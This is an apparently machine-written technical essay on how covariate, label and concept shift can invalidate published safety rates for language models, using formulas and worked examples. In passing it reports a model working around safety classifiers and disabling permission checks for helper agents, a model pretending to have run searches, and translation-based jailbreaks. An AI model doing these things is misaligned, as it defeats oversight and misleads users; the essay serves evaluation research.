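# Covariate, label and concept shift as threats to safety claims about language models

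## What a safety claim assumes about traffic, and three ways traffic can change

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data behind a conclusion and the data to which people later apply it. The idea comes from the study of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Most published numbers about the safety of language models come from tests in which a developer runs the model on a chosen set of conversations and reports the rate of responses that break the rules. A rate that was correct for those conversations can be wrong for the ones users have after release. The mix of inputs may differ from the tested one (covariate shift), harmful requests may make up a larger or smaller share (label shift), or people may have changed the standard for a safe response (concept shift).

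### An average over inputs, judged by a standard

A safety claim can take the form "at most 20 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns", where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Developers now publish such rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at OpenAI forecast them before a model's release. They drew conversations at random from an earlier model's traffic, cut each off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 turns after the release of GPT-5.4.

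Any such rate is an average. Write $x$ for everything the model sees before it answers: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the conversation so far and the latest user message. Let $u=1$ if the response breaks the standard in force, meaning the policy, law or expert judgment by which somebody labels responses, and $u=0$ otherwise. The rate of unsafe responses is then

$$R=\sum_x p(x)\,p(u=1\mid x).$$

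The first factor is how often the input occurs. The second is the probability that the model answers it unsafely. It is a probability because models usually choose their words with some randomness. The reference traffic, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$, consists of the inputs behind the safety evidence, and the deployment traffic, $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$, consists of the inputs the system receives in use. A test measures $R$ under $p_{\text{ref}}$, but anyone relying on the claim wants to know $R$ under $p_{\text{dep}}$.

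Reference traffic is always a selection, even when it comes from real use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, employees' chats and conversations with attached files, and they describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. How much the selection matters depends on the behaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran recent OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and compared the failure rates with those in current ChatGPT traffic. For three of the models, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the current rates on average. But old chats contain few agentic tasks, in which a model carries out long work with tools, and in the six categories closest to such tasks the errors were about 37 times larger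 than in the rest.

The system prompt belongs in $x$ because it changes what the model does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's own chat site improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. So the same user message is a different input in two apps whose system prompts differ.

Safety metrics usually include the standard by which replies are judged. For example, OpenAI scored a 2025 update of GPT-5 on a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks that the output is not disallowed under the relevant company policy. If the policy changes, the score can change even when every reply stays the same. Standards are also not always precise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress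 agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

### Why language models need two labels

A textbook classifier assigns one label to each input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph, and an error is a wrong label. For a language model, we need two labels, one for the request and one for the response. Let $h=1$ if the request seeks something the standard forbids, and $h=0$ otherwise. A request for a phishing email has $h=1$. The response has $u=0$ if the model declines and $u=1$ if it writes the email.

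OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations likewise separate what users write from how the model replies. The company estimated that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also scored GPT-5's replies as 91% compliant on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Neither figure can be calculated from the other. The 0.05% is not quite the share of messages with $h=1$, because a message can show suicidal thoughts without asking for anything forbidden, but it serves the same purpose here, as a measure of what users send.

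The label $h$ depends on the request and the standard, while $u$ also depends on the response, and therefore on the model that wrote it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) gives statistical certificates for judges, which are language models that label text in place of a human. Because of this distinction, what a certificate covers depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark contains responses, the certificate holds for a particular combination of prompts and response-writing model. OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts, so its certificate does not involve a response-writing model.

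### Per-request and per-traffic claims

Let $\pi=p(h=1)$ be the share of turns that are harmful requests, $f_1$ the failure rate among them, and $f_0$ the rate of unsafe responses to harmless requests. Then

$$R=\pi f_1+(1-\pi)f_0.$$

A per-request claim is about $f_1$, while a per-traffic claim is about $R$, the rate among all turns. Published safety reports contain both, often a page apart, and readers can easily mistake one for the other.

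Anthropic (2026) tested its Claude Haiku 5.5 model on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections. Haiku responded safely to every harmful request and refused one legitimate request (0.33%). The testers chose to make half the requests harmful, so the result is evidence about $f_1$ and needless refusals but not about $\pi$. The perfect score on harmful requests is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would get through 300 independent harmful requests without a failure about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$).

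The system card makes a per-traffic claim about Mythos 5.1's use inside Anthropic. Monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and launching helper agents with those checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The denominator includes all the ordinary work in which nothing of the kind came up.

A per-request claim also depends on traffic, because the rate $f_1$ is an average over $p(x\mid h=1)$, the mix of harmful requests. Haiku 5.5 handled every harmful election request safely but refused only 84.3% of a set of harmful coding requests. Neither result gives the failure rate for harmful requests in general, and a user population more interested in malware than in elections would see a rate closer to the coding result. OpenAI similarly notes that it chose the cases in its mental-health tests for their difficulty, so the error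 rates on them do not represent average traffic.

The term $f_0$ is easy to forget, but several of the misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues tracked, such as lying about tool use, can occur without a harmful request. For misuse, $f_0$ is often close to zero, so $R\approx\pi f_1$.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Probability theory allows two ways of writing the joint distribution of an input $x$ and a label $y$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks students' learning, puts them side by side and derives the three shifts from them:

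$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Each shift is a change in one factor while its partner stays put. For language models, $y$ may be $h$ or $u$.

**Covariate shift** is a change in $p(x)$ with $p(y\mid x)$ unchanged. Suppose a provider launches its app in Brazil and the share of Portuguese messages rises. The mix of messages changes, but any given message is as likely to be harmful as before, and the model answers it the same way.

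**Label shift** is a change in $p(y)$ with $p(x\mid y)$ unchanged. Suppose a rival service tightens its filters and its misusers switch to this one, doubling the number of harmful requests. This is a pure label shift only if the mix of requests within the harmful and harmless classes stays the same. If the newcomers all want phishing emails, the mix of harmful requests changes too.

**Concept shift** is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, meaning the same input gets a different label. Anthropic's tests on disordered eating treat requests for calorie targets below safe thresholds as potentially risky. If clinicians raised a threshold, some requests that had been acceptable would fall below it, and the model should no longer simply fulfil them. Standards can also expand to cover new risks. According to *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark built from regulations and company commitments, regulators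 have only begun in the past two years to codify the risks of model-weight theft, autonomous cyberattacks and synthetic-media manipulation of democratic processes.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) notes that a pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so monitoring inputs alone cannot detect it. Any method for estimating a failure rate from unlabelled traffic must make some assumption about which factor has stayed fixed.

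Label shift and covariate shift are usually rival assumptions. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(h=1\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid h=1)}{\pi\,p(x\mid h=1)+(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid h=0)},$$

so when $\pi$ changes and the two class distributions do not, the probability that an ambiguous message is harmful has to change. Consider a question about opening a lock without the key. Say it makes up one in 1,000 harmful requests and one in 10,000 harmless ones. If 1% of all requests are harmful, about 9% of the people asking have something forbidden in mind; if 2% are, about 17% do. Covariate shift rules out exactly this movement. The conflict disappears when the input settles the label completely, a case that the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out. If a written policy classifies every request from its text alone, then $h$ is a fixed function of $x$, and a change in the share of harmful requests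 can satisfy both definitions at once.

Whether label shift or covariate shift is the more natural assumption depends partly on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, restrict covariate shift to problems where the input determines the label, as a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They restrict label shift to problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. With a language model, the user's purpose comes before the words of the request, so $h$ resembles the disease. The response comes after the input, so $u$ resembles the fraud verdict. It is therefore reasonable to assume label shift for $h$ and covariate shift for $u$ in the same system, but either assumption can fail even when the causal order fits.

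In real traffic, both factors can change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list such cases, and in 2012 they considered them impossible to solve. They also warn that adversaries, such as spammers working around a filter, can introduce any kind of shift. People who try to talk a language model out of its rules can do the same.

### Rival names

The literature uses these terms loosely, so readers have to check each paper's formulas. "Concept drift" is the oldest of the current terms. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites work on tracking it by Schlimmer and Granger (1986) and by Widmer and Kubat (1996). Some authors have since stretched the term to cover any change in the data. "Covariate shift" dates from around 2000. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that gives two definitions of it that are not equivalent,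 and another that defines it as a change in $p(y\mid x)$, which most authors hold constant. They recommend "dataset shift", a name from a 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and others, for any difference in the joint distribution between training and use.

| Name used here | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | population drift |
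| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | prior probability shift, shifting priors, change in class distribution |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(x)$, in the pure case | concept drift, conditional shift, functional relation change, class definition change |

Their proposal did not end the confusion, and their own paper contains a slip. Its formal definition of prior probability shift correctly holds $p(x\mid y)$ constant, but its concluding summary prints $p(y\mid x)$. More recently, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats concept shift, conditional shift and concept drift as synonyms. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the usual formula for label shift but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class, which is a harder problem because the old data contain no examples of that class.

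### When the model changes instead

A developer can also replace the model, and then $p(u=1\mid x)$ changes with no shift in traffic or standard. To keep the cases apart, split that probability over the possible responses $a$:

$$p(u=1\mid x)=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(u=1\mid x,a).$$

The first factor depends on the system that answers, so a new model changes it. The second depends on the standard, and this is the factor that concept shift changes, as the term applies to safety claims. The values of $u$ alone can't distinguish these two changes, but $h$ helps distinguish them because a new policy can make a given request harmful and a model update cannot.

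"Model" here has to mean the whole answering system, including its filters. In *AIR-BENCH Live*, the perfect scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 come entirely from moderation that blocked the prompts before they reached the models, so those scores would no longer apply if the moderation were removed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a failure rate measured on one does not apply to the other. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* similarly proposes recomputing the certificate on fresh labelled samples when the model that writes the responses changes.

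Williams and colleagues measured the effect of traffic with the model held fixed. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the period of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and from its own period, then compared the failure rates. Traffic accounted for less of the forecasting error than they had expected. If the simulation had reproduced ChatGPT's real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The largest actual error was for calculator hacking, which they forecast at 1.7 per 100,000 turns but which occurred at a rate of 35.2. They attributed this error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

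A factor of 2.5 still turns 20 unsafe responses into 50. It also comes from comparing neighbouring releases, and the researchers say it is no evidence of robustness to a sudden jump in what models can do. In practice, the two kinds of change tend to happen together. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasons among the reasons why old traffic may stop matching new. It also notes that users adapt to what a new model can do, which means that a release can change the traffic on which the developer's forecast depended.

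### A running example

Consider an invented chat service whose reference traffic has these proportions:

| Kind of turn | Turns | Unsafe responses | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in English | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Harmful request in another language | 100 | 11 | 11% |
| Harmless request | 99,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All turns | 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% |

Harmful requests are 1% of turns, so $\pi=0.01$. The failure rate among them is $f_1=0.9\times 1\%+0.1\times 11\%=2\%$. With $f_0=0$, the failure rate over all turns is $R=0.01\times 0.02=0.0002$, or 20 per 100,000. The service's operator can truthfully make the per-request claim "at most 2% of harmful requests get an unsafe response" and the per-traffic claim "at most 20 unsafe responses per 100,000 turns", but both rates are exactly at their claimed limits.

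The example assumes its figures are exact. In a real sample of 100,000 turns, a true rate of 20 would give counts that vary by four or five either way by chance. The example leaves out this noise so that any later change in the figures comes from a shift. The zero for harmless requests is also a simplification, which restricts the example to misuse.

The elevenfold gap between languages in the example is large enough that the 100 harmful requests in other languages produce more unsafe responses than the 900 in English. Published results include both smaller and larger gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated safety systems, reports that Deng and colleagues found prompts in low-resource languages, those with little training text, about three times as likely as prompts in high-resource ones to elicit harmful content, even when users had no hostile intent.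 In deliberate attacks, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that translating unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages raised the rate at which they got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

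## What unlabelled traffic can and cannot reveal

Once the chat service in the running example is in use, its operator has plenty of data but few labels. The logs contain every conversation, so with enough turns the operator can learn the deployment traffic $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ as precisely as it needs. But it has to pay human reviewers or run a judge to learn which requests were harmful or which responses broke the standard. A label-free estimator uses labelled reference data and unlabelled deployment data to estimate a failure rate or error rate on the deployment traffic without labels for that traffic.

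Such an estimate can be wrong in a way that more data cannot correct. A quantity is identified if the available data and the stated assumptions fix it uniquely, and the estimate then approaches the true value as data accumulate. If two values fit the same data and assumptions, the operator cannot tell which is right, however many more conversations it logs.

### What an assumption has to supply

Let $y$ stand for either label, $h$ or $u$. The operator can learn $p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)$ from the reference data and $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ from the logs, but still lacks $p_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$, the probability of the label given the input in deployment. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) asked how much one must know about $p_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$ to determine a classifier's accuracy. For language models, the classifier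 could be a guard, which flags harmful requests or unsafe responses.

They prove in Proposition 1 that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the deployment data is identified if and only if the assumptions, together with $p_{\text{ref}}(x,y)$ and $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$, fix $p_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$. If $p_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$ is fixed, every error rate can be calculated from it and $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$. If it is not, suppose that two candidates for it, $p$ and $p'$, both fit everything known but disagree about the probability that $y=1$ on some inputs that occur in deployment. Build a classifier that answers 0 where $p$ gives $y=1$ the higher probability and 1 where $p'$ does. On each of those inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong if $p$ is the truth than if $p'$ is, so the same data are compatible with two different accuracies.

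The result is about an arbitrary classifier, and the proof uses one chosen to have different error rates under the two candidates. A particular guard might have the same error rate under both. Likewise, the rate of unsafe responses $R$ is an average of $p_{\text{dep}}(u=1\mid x)$ over the traffic, so two candidates can disagree about individual inputs and still give the same $R$. But an operator without labels cannot tell whether the disagreements cancel.

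Covariate shift and label shift both meet the proposition's requirement. Under covariate shift, $p_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, provided that every input in deployment also occurs in the reference traffic. Under label shift, the operator can usually work out the deployment label shares from $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ and then get $p_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$ from Bayes' rule. In either case, the error rate follows from reweighting the labelled reference examples, with weights $p_{\text{dep}}(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for covariate shift and $p_{\text{dep}}(y)/p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for label shift.

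### The same data, two error rates

The two assumptions lead to different answers. Garg and colleagues show in Corollary 1 that no method of estimating accuracy works under every kind of shift unless one restricts the classifier. They illustrate this with a case where the operator knows that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, but not which.

Each input in their example is a single number. Inputs with $y=0$ follow a bell curve with variance 1 centred on $\mu_1$, and inputs with $y=1$ follow the same curve centred on $\mu_2$. In the reference data, a share $\alpha$ of inputs have $y=0$. The deployment inputs again follow a mixture of the two curves, but with weight $\beta$ on the first:

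$$p_{\text{dep}}(x)=\beta\,\phi(x-\mu_1)+(1-\beta)\,\phi(x-\mu_2),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard bell curve. Take $\mu_1=0$, $\mu_2=2$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, and a classifier that never flags anything, so that its error rate is the share of inputs with $y=1$. Under label shift, each curve still belongs to its class and the error rate is 80%. Under covariate shift, each value of $x$ keeps its old probability of $y=1$. The curves overlap, so many inputs near the upper one keep a sizeable chance of having $y=0$. Averaging the old probabilities over the new inputs gives an error rate of 66.5%.

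The two error rates are equal for some classifiers, although Garg and colleagues write that they always differ. One term in their derivation has the wrong sign, and with the right sign the differences can cancel. For example, a classifier that flags every input above the midpoint, $x=1$, is wrong 15.9% of the time under either assumption. Their corollary still holds because it requires only one classifier whose error rates differ. It also applies to their own estimator, average thresholded confidence, as they acknowledge.

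As recently as 2026, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* described research on estimating performance without labels as relying mainly on strong assumptions about where the change originates.

### A dual-use prompt

A prompt is dual-use if the answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* opens with a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or planning to build explosives.

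Suppose that the standard forbids giving such help to people who mean harm, so $h=1$ when the user is malicious. In the reference traffic, malicious users send 1% of turns, always with the same ambiguous prompt. Benign users send that prompt in 9% of their turns. The prompt therefore makes up $0.01+0.99\times 0.09=9.91\%$ of the reference traffic, and the chance that it came from a malicious user is $0.01/0.0991\approx 10.1\%$. After release, the prompt's share rises to 20%. How much of the traffic is now malicious?

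Under covariate shift, the chance that a sender of the prompt is malicious stays at 10.1%, so

$$\pi_{\text{dep}}=0.20\times\frac{0.01}{0.0991}\approx 2.0\%.$$

Under label shift, the 10.1% is free to move, but benign users still send the prompt in 9% of their turns and malicious users in all of theirs:

$$0.20=\pi_{\text{dep}}+0.09\,(1-\pi_{\text{dep}}),\qquad \pi_{\text{dep}}=\frac{0.11}{0.91}\approx 12.1\%.$$

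| Per 100,000 turns | Reference traffic | Deployment under covariate shift | Deployment under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from a malicious user | 1,000 | 2,018 | 12,088 |
| Prompt from a benign user | 8,910 | 17,982 | 7,912 |
| Anything else, from a benign user | 90,090 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Chance that a sender of the prompt is malicious | 10.1% | 10.1% | 60.4% |

In both versions of the deployment traffic, 20,000 turns contain the prompt and 80,000 do not. The logs are identical, even though the malicious share differs by a factor of six.

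The difference is large enough to decide whether a safety claim is true. Suppose the model gives detailed help in 5% of its replies to the prompt, whoever sends it. The number of unsafe responses per 100,000 turns is then 50 on the reference traffic, about 101 under covariate shift and about 604 under label shift. A per-traffic claim of "at most 200" would therefore hold under covariate shift but not under label shift. The per-request failure rate stays at 5% in all three cases because all malicious users in this example send the same prompt.

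If the operator wants the fewest errors, the better guard also depends on which shift is assumed. Under covariate shift, a guard that never flags the prompt would be wrong on 2.0% of turns, while one that always flags it would be wrong on 18.0%, all of them benign. Under label shift, never flagging would be wrong on 12.1% of turns and always flagging on 7.9%. Garg and colleagues make the general point that identifying a classifier's accuracy is as hard as identifying the best classifier.

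Caution without labels also has a drawback. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a set of plausible labels and must include the true one often enough for every class. They construct two versions of the deployment data with the same inputs, and in one region of those inputs only one version contains members of a certain class. A rule that uses no deployment labels must treat both versions alike. If it includes the class in that region often enough to be reliable in both, its sets are needlessly large in the version where the class is absent. Similarly, the chat service could restrict the prompt in case the 12.1% figure is right. If the 2.0% figure is right, the restriction affects almost 18,000 benign turns in every 100,000.

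The malicious share of traffic could also be something other than 2.0% or 12.1%. In the week before the Fourth of July, many more benign users might ask about fireworks while malicious users remain 1% of traffic. The prompt could then reach 20% of traffic if benign users sent it in 19.2% of their turns. This change is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift, and both estimates would be too high. If we know only that malicious users send nothing but this prompt, their share could be anything from 0 to 20%.

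### When the two assumptions agree

How far apart the estimates lie depends on how well the input predicts the label. Tasche (2014), in *Exact fit of simple finite mixture models*, worked out the relationship while studying forecasts of credit defaults. If the new inputs are a mixture of the two old class distributions, as label shift requires, then

$$\hat\pi_{\text{cov}}=(1-R_0^2)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}+R_0^2\,\hat\pi_{\text{lab}},\qquad R_0^2=\frac{\operatorname{var}_{\text{ref}}\big[p_{\text{ref}}(h=1\mid x)\big]}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(1-\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

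Here $\hat\pi_{\text{cov}}$ and $\hat\pi_{\text{lab}}$ are the estimates under covariate shift and label shift. $R_0^2$ (unrelated to the failure rate $R$) runs from 0, when the input carries no information about the label, to 1, when the input determines the label. For the dual-use prompt, $R_0^2$ is about 0.092, so the covariate-shift estimate moves only 9% of the way from 1% to 12.1%. In the bell-curve example it is about 0.55. If the true shift is a label shift, an operator who assumes covariate shift will always underestimate the change.

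When $R_0^2=1$, the two estimates are equal. This is the case, mentioned earlier, in which $h$ is a fixed function of the input, and there the agreement extends to the weights themselves. Take any harmful input $x$. Since no harmless request has this text, $p_{\text{ref}}(x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid h=1)$. Under label shift, $p_{\text{dep}}(x)=\pi_{\text{dep}}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid h=1)$. Dividing gives

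$$\frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{dep}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The left side is the covariate-shift weight and the right side is the label-shift weight. The same calculation works for harmless inputs, so each reference example gets the same weight under both methods, and both return the same error rate. *Environment and Distribution Shift* recommends label-shift methods in such cases because a few label shares are easier to work with than a distribution over long texts.

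If the mix of texts within a class changes, the label-shift condition fails and the weights no longer match, even though $h$ is still a function of the text.

Hidden intent breaks the agreement. In the dual-use example, a malicious user and a benign one send exactly the same words, so no function of $x$ can return the right $h$ for both. A better guard would not help, because the text does not show the user's intent.

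This failure can be explained by treating the user's purpose as a part of the input that was never logged. Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that covariate shift can hold for a full set of inputs and fail once part of it is dropped or summarised. The property is guaranteed to survive only if the summary keeps everything in the input that bears on the label. Here, $p(h\mid x)$ can change because $x$ leaves out the purpose; if $x$ included it, the probability would be fixed at 0 or 1.

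The same thing happens when an operator keeps only a summary of the text. Suppose a log records only topics, and the topic "fireworks" covers two prompts, one with a 1% chance of coming from a malicious user and the other with a 50% chance. If the riskier prompt goes from 10% to 50% of the topic's traffic, the chance for the topic as a whole rises from 5.9% to 25.5%, although neither prompt's own chance has changed. Summarising the text does not break the label shift assumption in this way. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that if $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same, so does the distribution of any fixed classifier's output given $y$. This allows an operator to correct for label shift using only a guard's flags.

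### Cause and effect

An operator choosing between the assumptions needs a reason from outside the data. The causal direction between label and input, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues use to separate the two shifts, can provide one. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect carries no information about how common the cause is, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

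In handwriting, the label causes the input, because a person decides to write a 7 and then draws it. If 7s become more common, people still draw them in the same way, so $p(\text{image}\mid\text{digit})$ does not change, as label shift requires. When the input causes the label instead, $p(y\mid x)$ describes the mechanism that produces the label, so covariate shift, which holds $p(y\mid x)$ fixed, is the more plausible assumption.

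For harmful requests, the causal direction depends on who assigns the label. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) classifies common language tasks by causal direction and puts intent classification in a mixed category. The intent causes the text if writers reveal their intent before writing, but the text causes the label if other people read it and judge the intent.

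Safety evaluations commonly label prompts from their text alone. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and used a reasoning model to sort them into benign, dual-use and malicious from the prompt alone. With labels like these, a change in traffic is almost automatically a covariate shift, as long as the labeller and its instructions stay the same. However, the labels record only apparent intent. If the firework prompt rose to 20% of traffic, such a labeller would correctly classify 20% of prompts as dual-use, but this would not show whether 2.0% or 12.1% of the users mean harm.

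Benchmarks that vary the intent have the same limit. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) contains sets of three prompts that share roughly the same underlying task but differ in intent, with one benign, one dual-use and one malicious. These sets are a good way to test whether a model adjusts its help to the intent a user expresses, but they can't measure how many of the people who send the dual-use version are hiding a malicious purpose.

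The choice of standard also affects the unsafe-response label. Suppose a response is unsafe when it helps a malicious user. Then $p(u=1\mid x)$ is the probability of helping multiplied by $p(h=1\mid x)$, so it rises when the share of malicious senders rises. An operator using this standard cannot consistently assume both label shift for $h$ and covariate shift for $u$. The two assumptions are compatible only if the label $u$ depends on the conversation alone.

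OpenAI has moved its policy in that direction, though for other reasons. Yuan and colleagues found that refusals based on intent were brittle. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information. Under the revised policy on illicit behaviour, the main test is whether the response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which a reviewer can judge without knowing who the user is. So with a fixed model and a fixed policy, $p(u=1\mid x)$ should stay the same when the user population changes, and covariate shift becomes a defensible assumption for $u$.

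Causal reasoning makes an assumption plausible but does not prove it. Jin and colleagues surveyed more than 100 published results on learning from partly labelled data and 30 on adapting models to new domains, and found them consistent with the causal account. They also note that the independence of cause and mechanism can fail, for instance when someone tailors a question to a respondent they know. Malicious users often do this with language models by rephrasing a request after a refusal, so the wording of harmful requests, $p(x\mid h=1)$, depends on what the model refuses. I expect label shift to describe a sudden influx of ordinary misusers better than it describes a few persistent attackers.

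### Testing an assumption without labels

Unlabelled traffic cannot refute the central assumption of covariate shift, which is that $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) observes that the new inputs may follow any distribution under covariate shift. Whatever the operator finds in the logs is therefore compatible with the assumption. The operator can check only the side condition that the reference traffic contains every kind of input now in use.

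Label shift is partly testable, because it requires the new inputs to be a mixture of the old harmful and harmless distributions. In the dual-use example, the prompt's share of traffic must equal $0.09+0.91\,\pi_{\text{dep}}$, which cannot be below 9%. If the share fell to 5%, the operator could rule out label shift. All the remaining traffic comes from benign users, so the proportions within it must stay the same, and a surge in cooking questions relative to coding questions would also rule out label shift. Passing both checks is only weak evidence for label shift, because the Fourth of July scenario passes them too if the other benign questions all shrink in proportion.

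Even when label shift holds, unlabelled traffic may not determine the share of each label. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2023) gives an example with three labels and an input that takes only two values. Even with $p(x\mid y)$ and the distribution of inputs known exactly, the share of one label can be anything from 0 to about 18%. Determining the shares requires at least as many distinguishable kinds of input as labels. A guard that only flags or passes requests therefore cannot determine the shares of harmless requests, phishing and self-harm, but it can determine the shares of harmful and harmless requests if it flags the two at different rates.

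The interpretation of an observed change also depends on what is assumed to stay fixed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) studies tests that use a model's predictions in place of missing labels. It attributes a deviation to a change in the label shares if $p(x\mid y)$ is assumed fixed, and to a change in $p(y\mid x)$ if $p(x)$ is assumed fixed.

### Why a pure concept shift is invisible

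Suppose that $p(y\mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ and the model stay the same. The operator monitors inputs, responses, refusal rates, the model's confidence and the flags raised by a fixed guard. A short proof shows that none of these signals can detect the change.

Let $a$ be everything the fixed model and guard produce for input $x$. Since they have not changed, $p(a\mid x)$ is the same as before. Therefore

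$$p_{\text{dep}}(x,a)=p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,p(a\mid x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,p(a\mid x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x,a).$$

A log of $n$ independent turns, $D=(x_1,a_1,\dots,x_n,a_n)$, thus has the same distribution before and after the shift, and so does any statistic $T(D)$ calculated from it. The label's probability is not used in the calculation, so it can change by any amount without affecting $T$.

An alarm built on such a statistic goes off no more often after a concept shift than before it, so one that gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary weeks will go off in 5% of the weeks after the shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives an extreme case, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the photographs stay the same. In tests reported by *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), pure concept drift changed none of the monitored measures,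 which is consistent with the proof.

A concept shift can happen without anyone rewriting a policy. If the dual-use prompt stays at its original 9.91% of traffic, but malicious senders replace 4,000 of its benign senders per 100,000 turns, the malicious share of traffic rises from 1% to 5%. The model still helps 5% of the time, so unsafe responses rise from 50 to 250 per 100,000. The claim of "at most 200" is now silently invalid, meaning it has become false while every monitored quantity stays in its normal range.

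The proof requires $p(x)$ to stay exactly the same. If users complain about the responses in later messages, the inputs change and a monitor may detect the change. The proof also doesn't cover fresh labels or a judge with new instructions, because neither is a fixed function of the old inputs and outputs.

The table sets out what each assumption provides. It takes the model as fixed and the supply of unlabelled traffic as unlimited.

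| Shift | Assumption needed | What is then identified | Can unlabelled traffic test the assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(y\mid x)$ is unchanged, and the reference traffic contains every kind of deployment input | $p_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$, and so the rate of the label and the error rate of any guard | Only the part about kinds of input; any $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ is compatible with an unchanged $p(y\mid x)$ |
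| Label shift | $p(x\mid y)$ is unchanged, the reference traffic contains every label, and the inputs can tell the labels apart | The new label shares, then $p_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$ and the error rate of any guard | Partly; inputs that fit no mixture of the old classes refute it, but a good fit does not prove it |
| Concept shift with $p(x)$ fixed | The new $p(y\mid x)$ itself, from fresh labels or a known rule for relabelling | Nothing about the new label rates without that information | No; the logs have the same distribution as if nothing had changed |
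| Any combination of shifts | None | Only $p_{\text{dep}}(x)$ and how the model responds to it | There is no assumption to test |

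## When the mix of inputs changes

In a covariate shift, some kinds of input become more common and others less, but the old labelled results are still correct for each kind. An operator can update a failure rate without new labels by weighting the old results to match the new traffic, a method called importance weighting. Pollsters do much the same when they reach too few young voters and give each young respondent extra weight.

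### Reweighting the reference results

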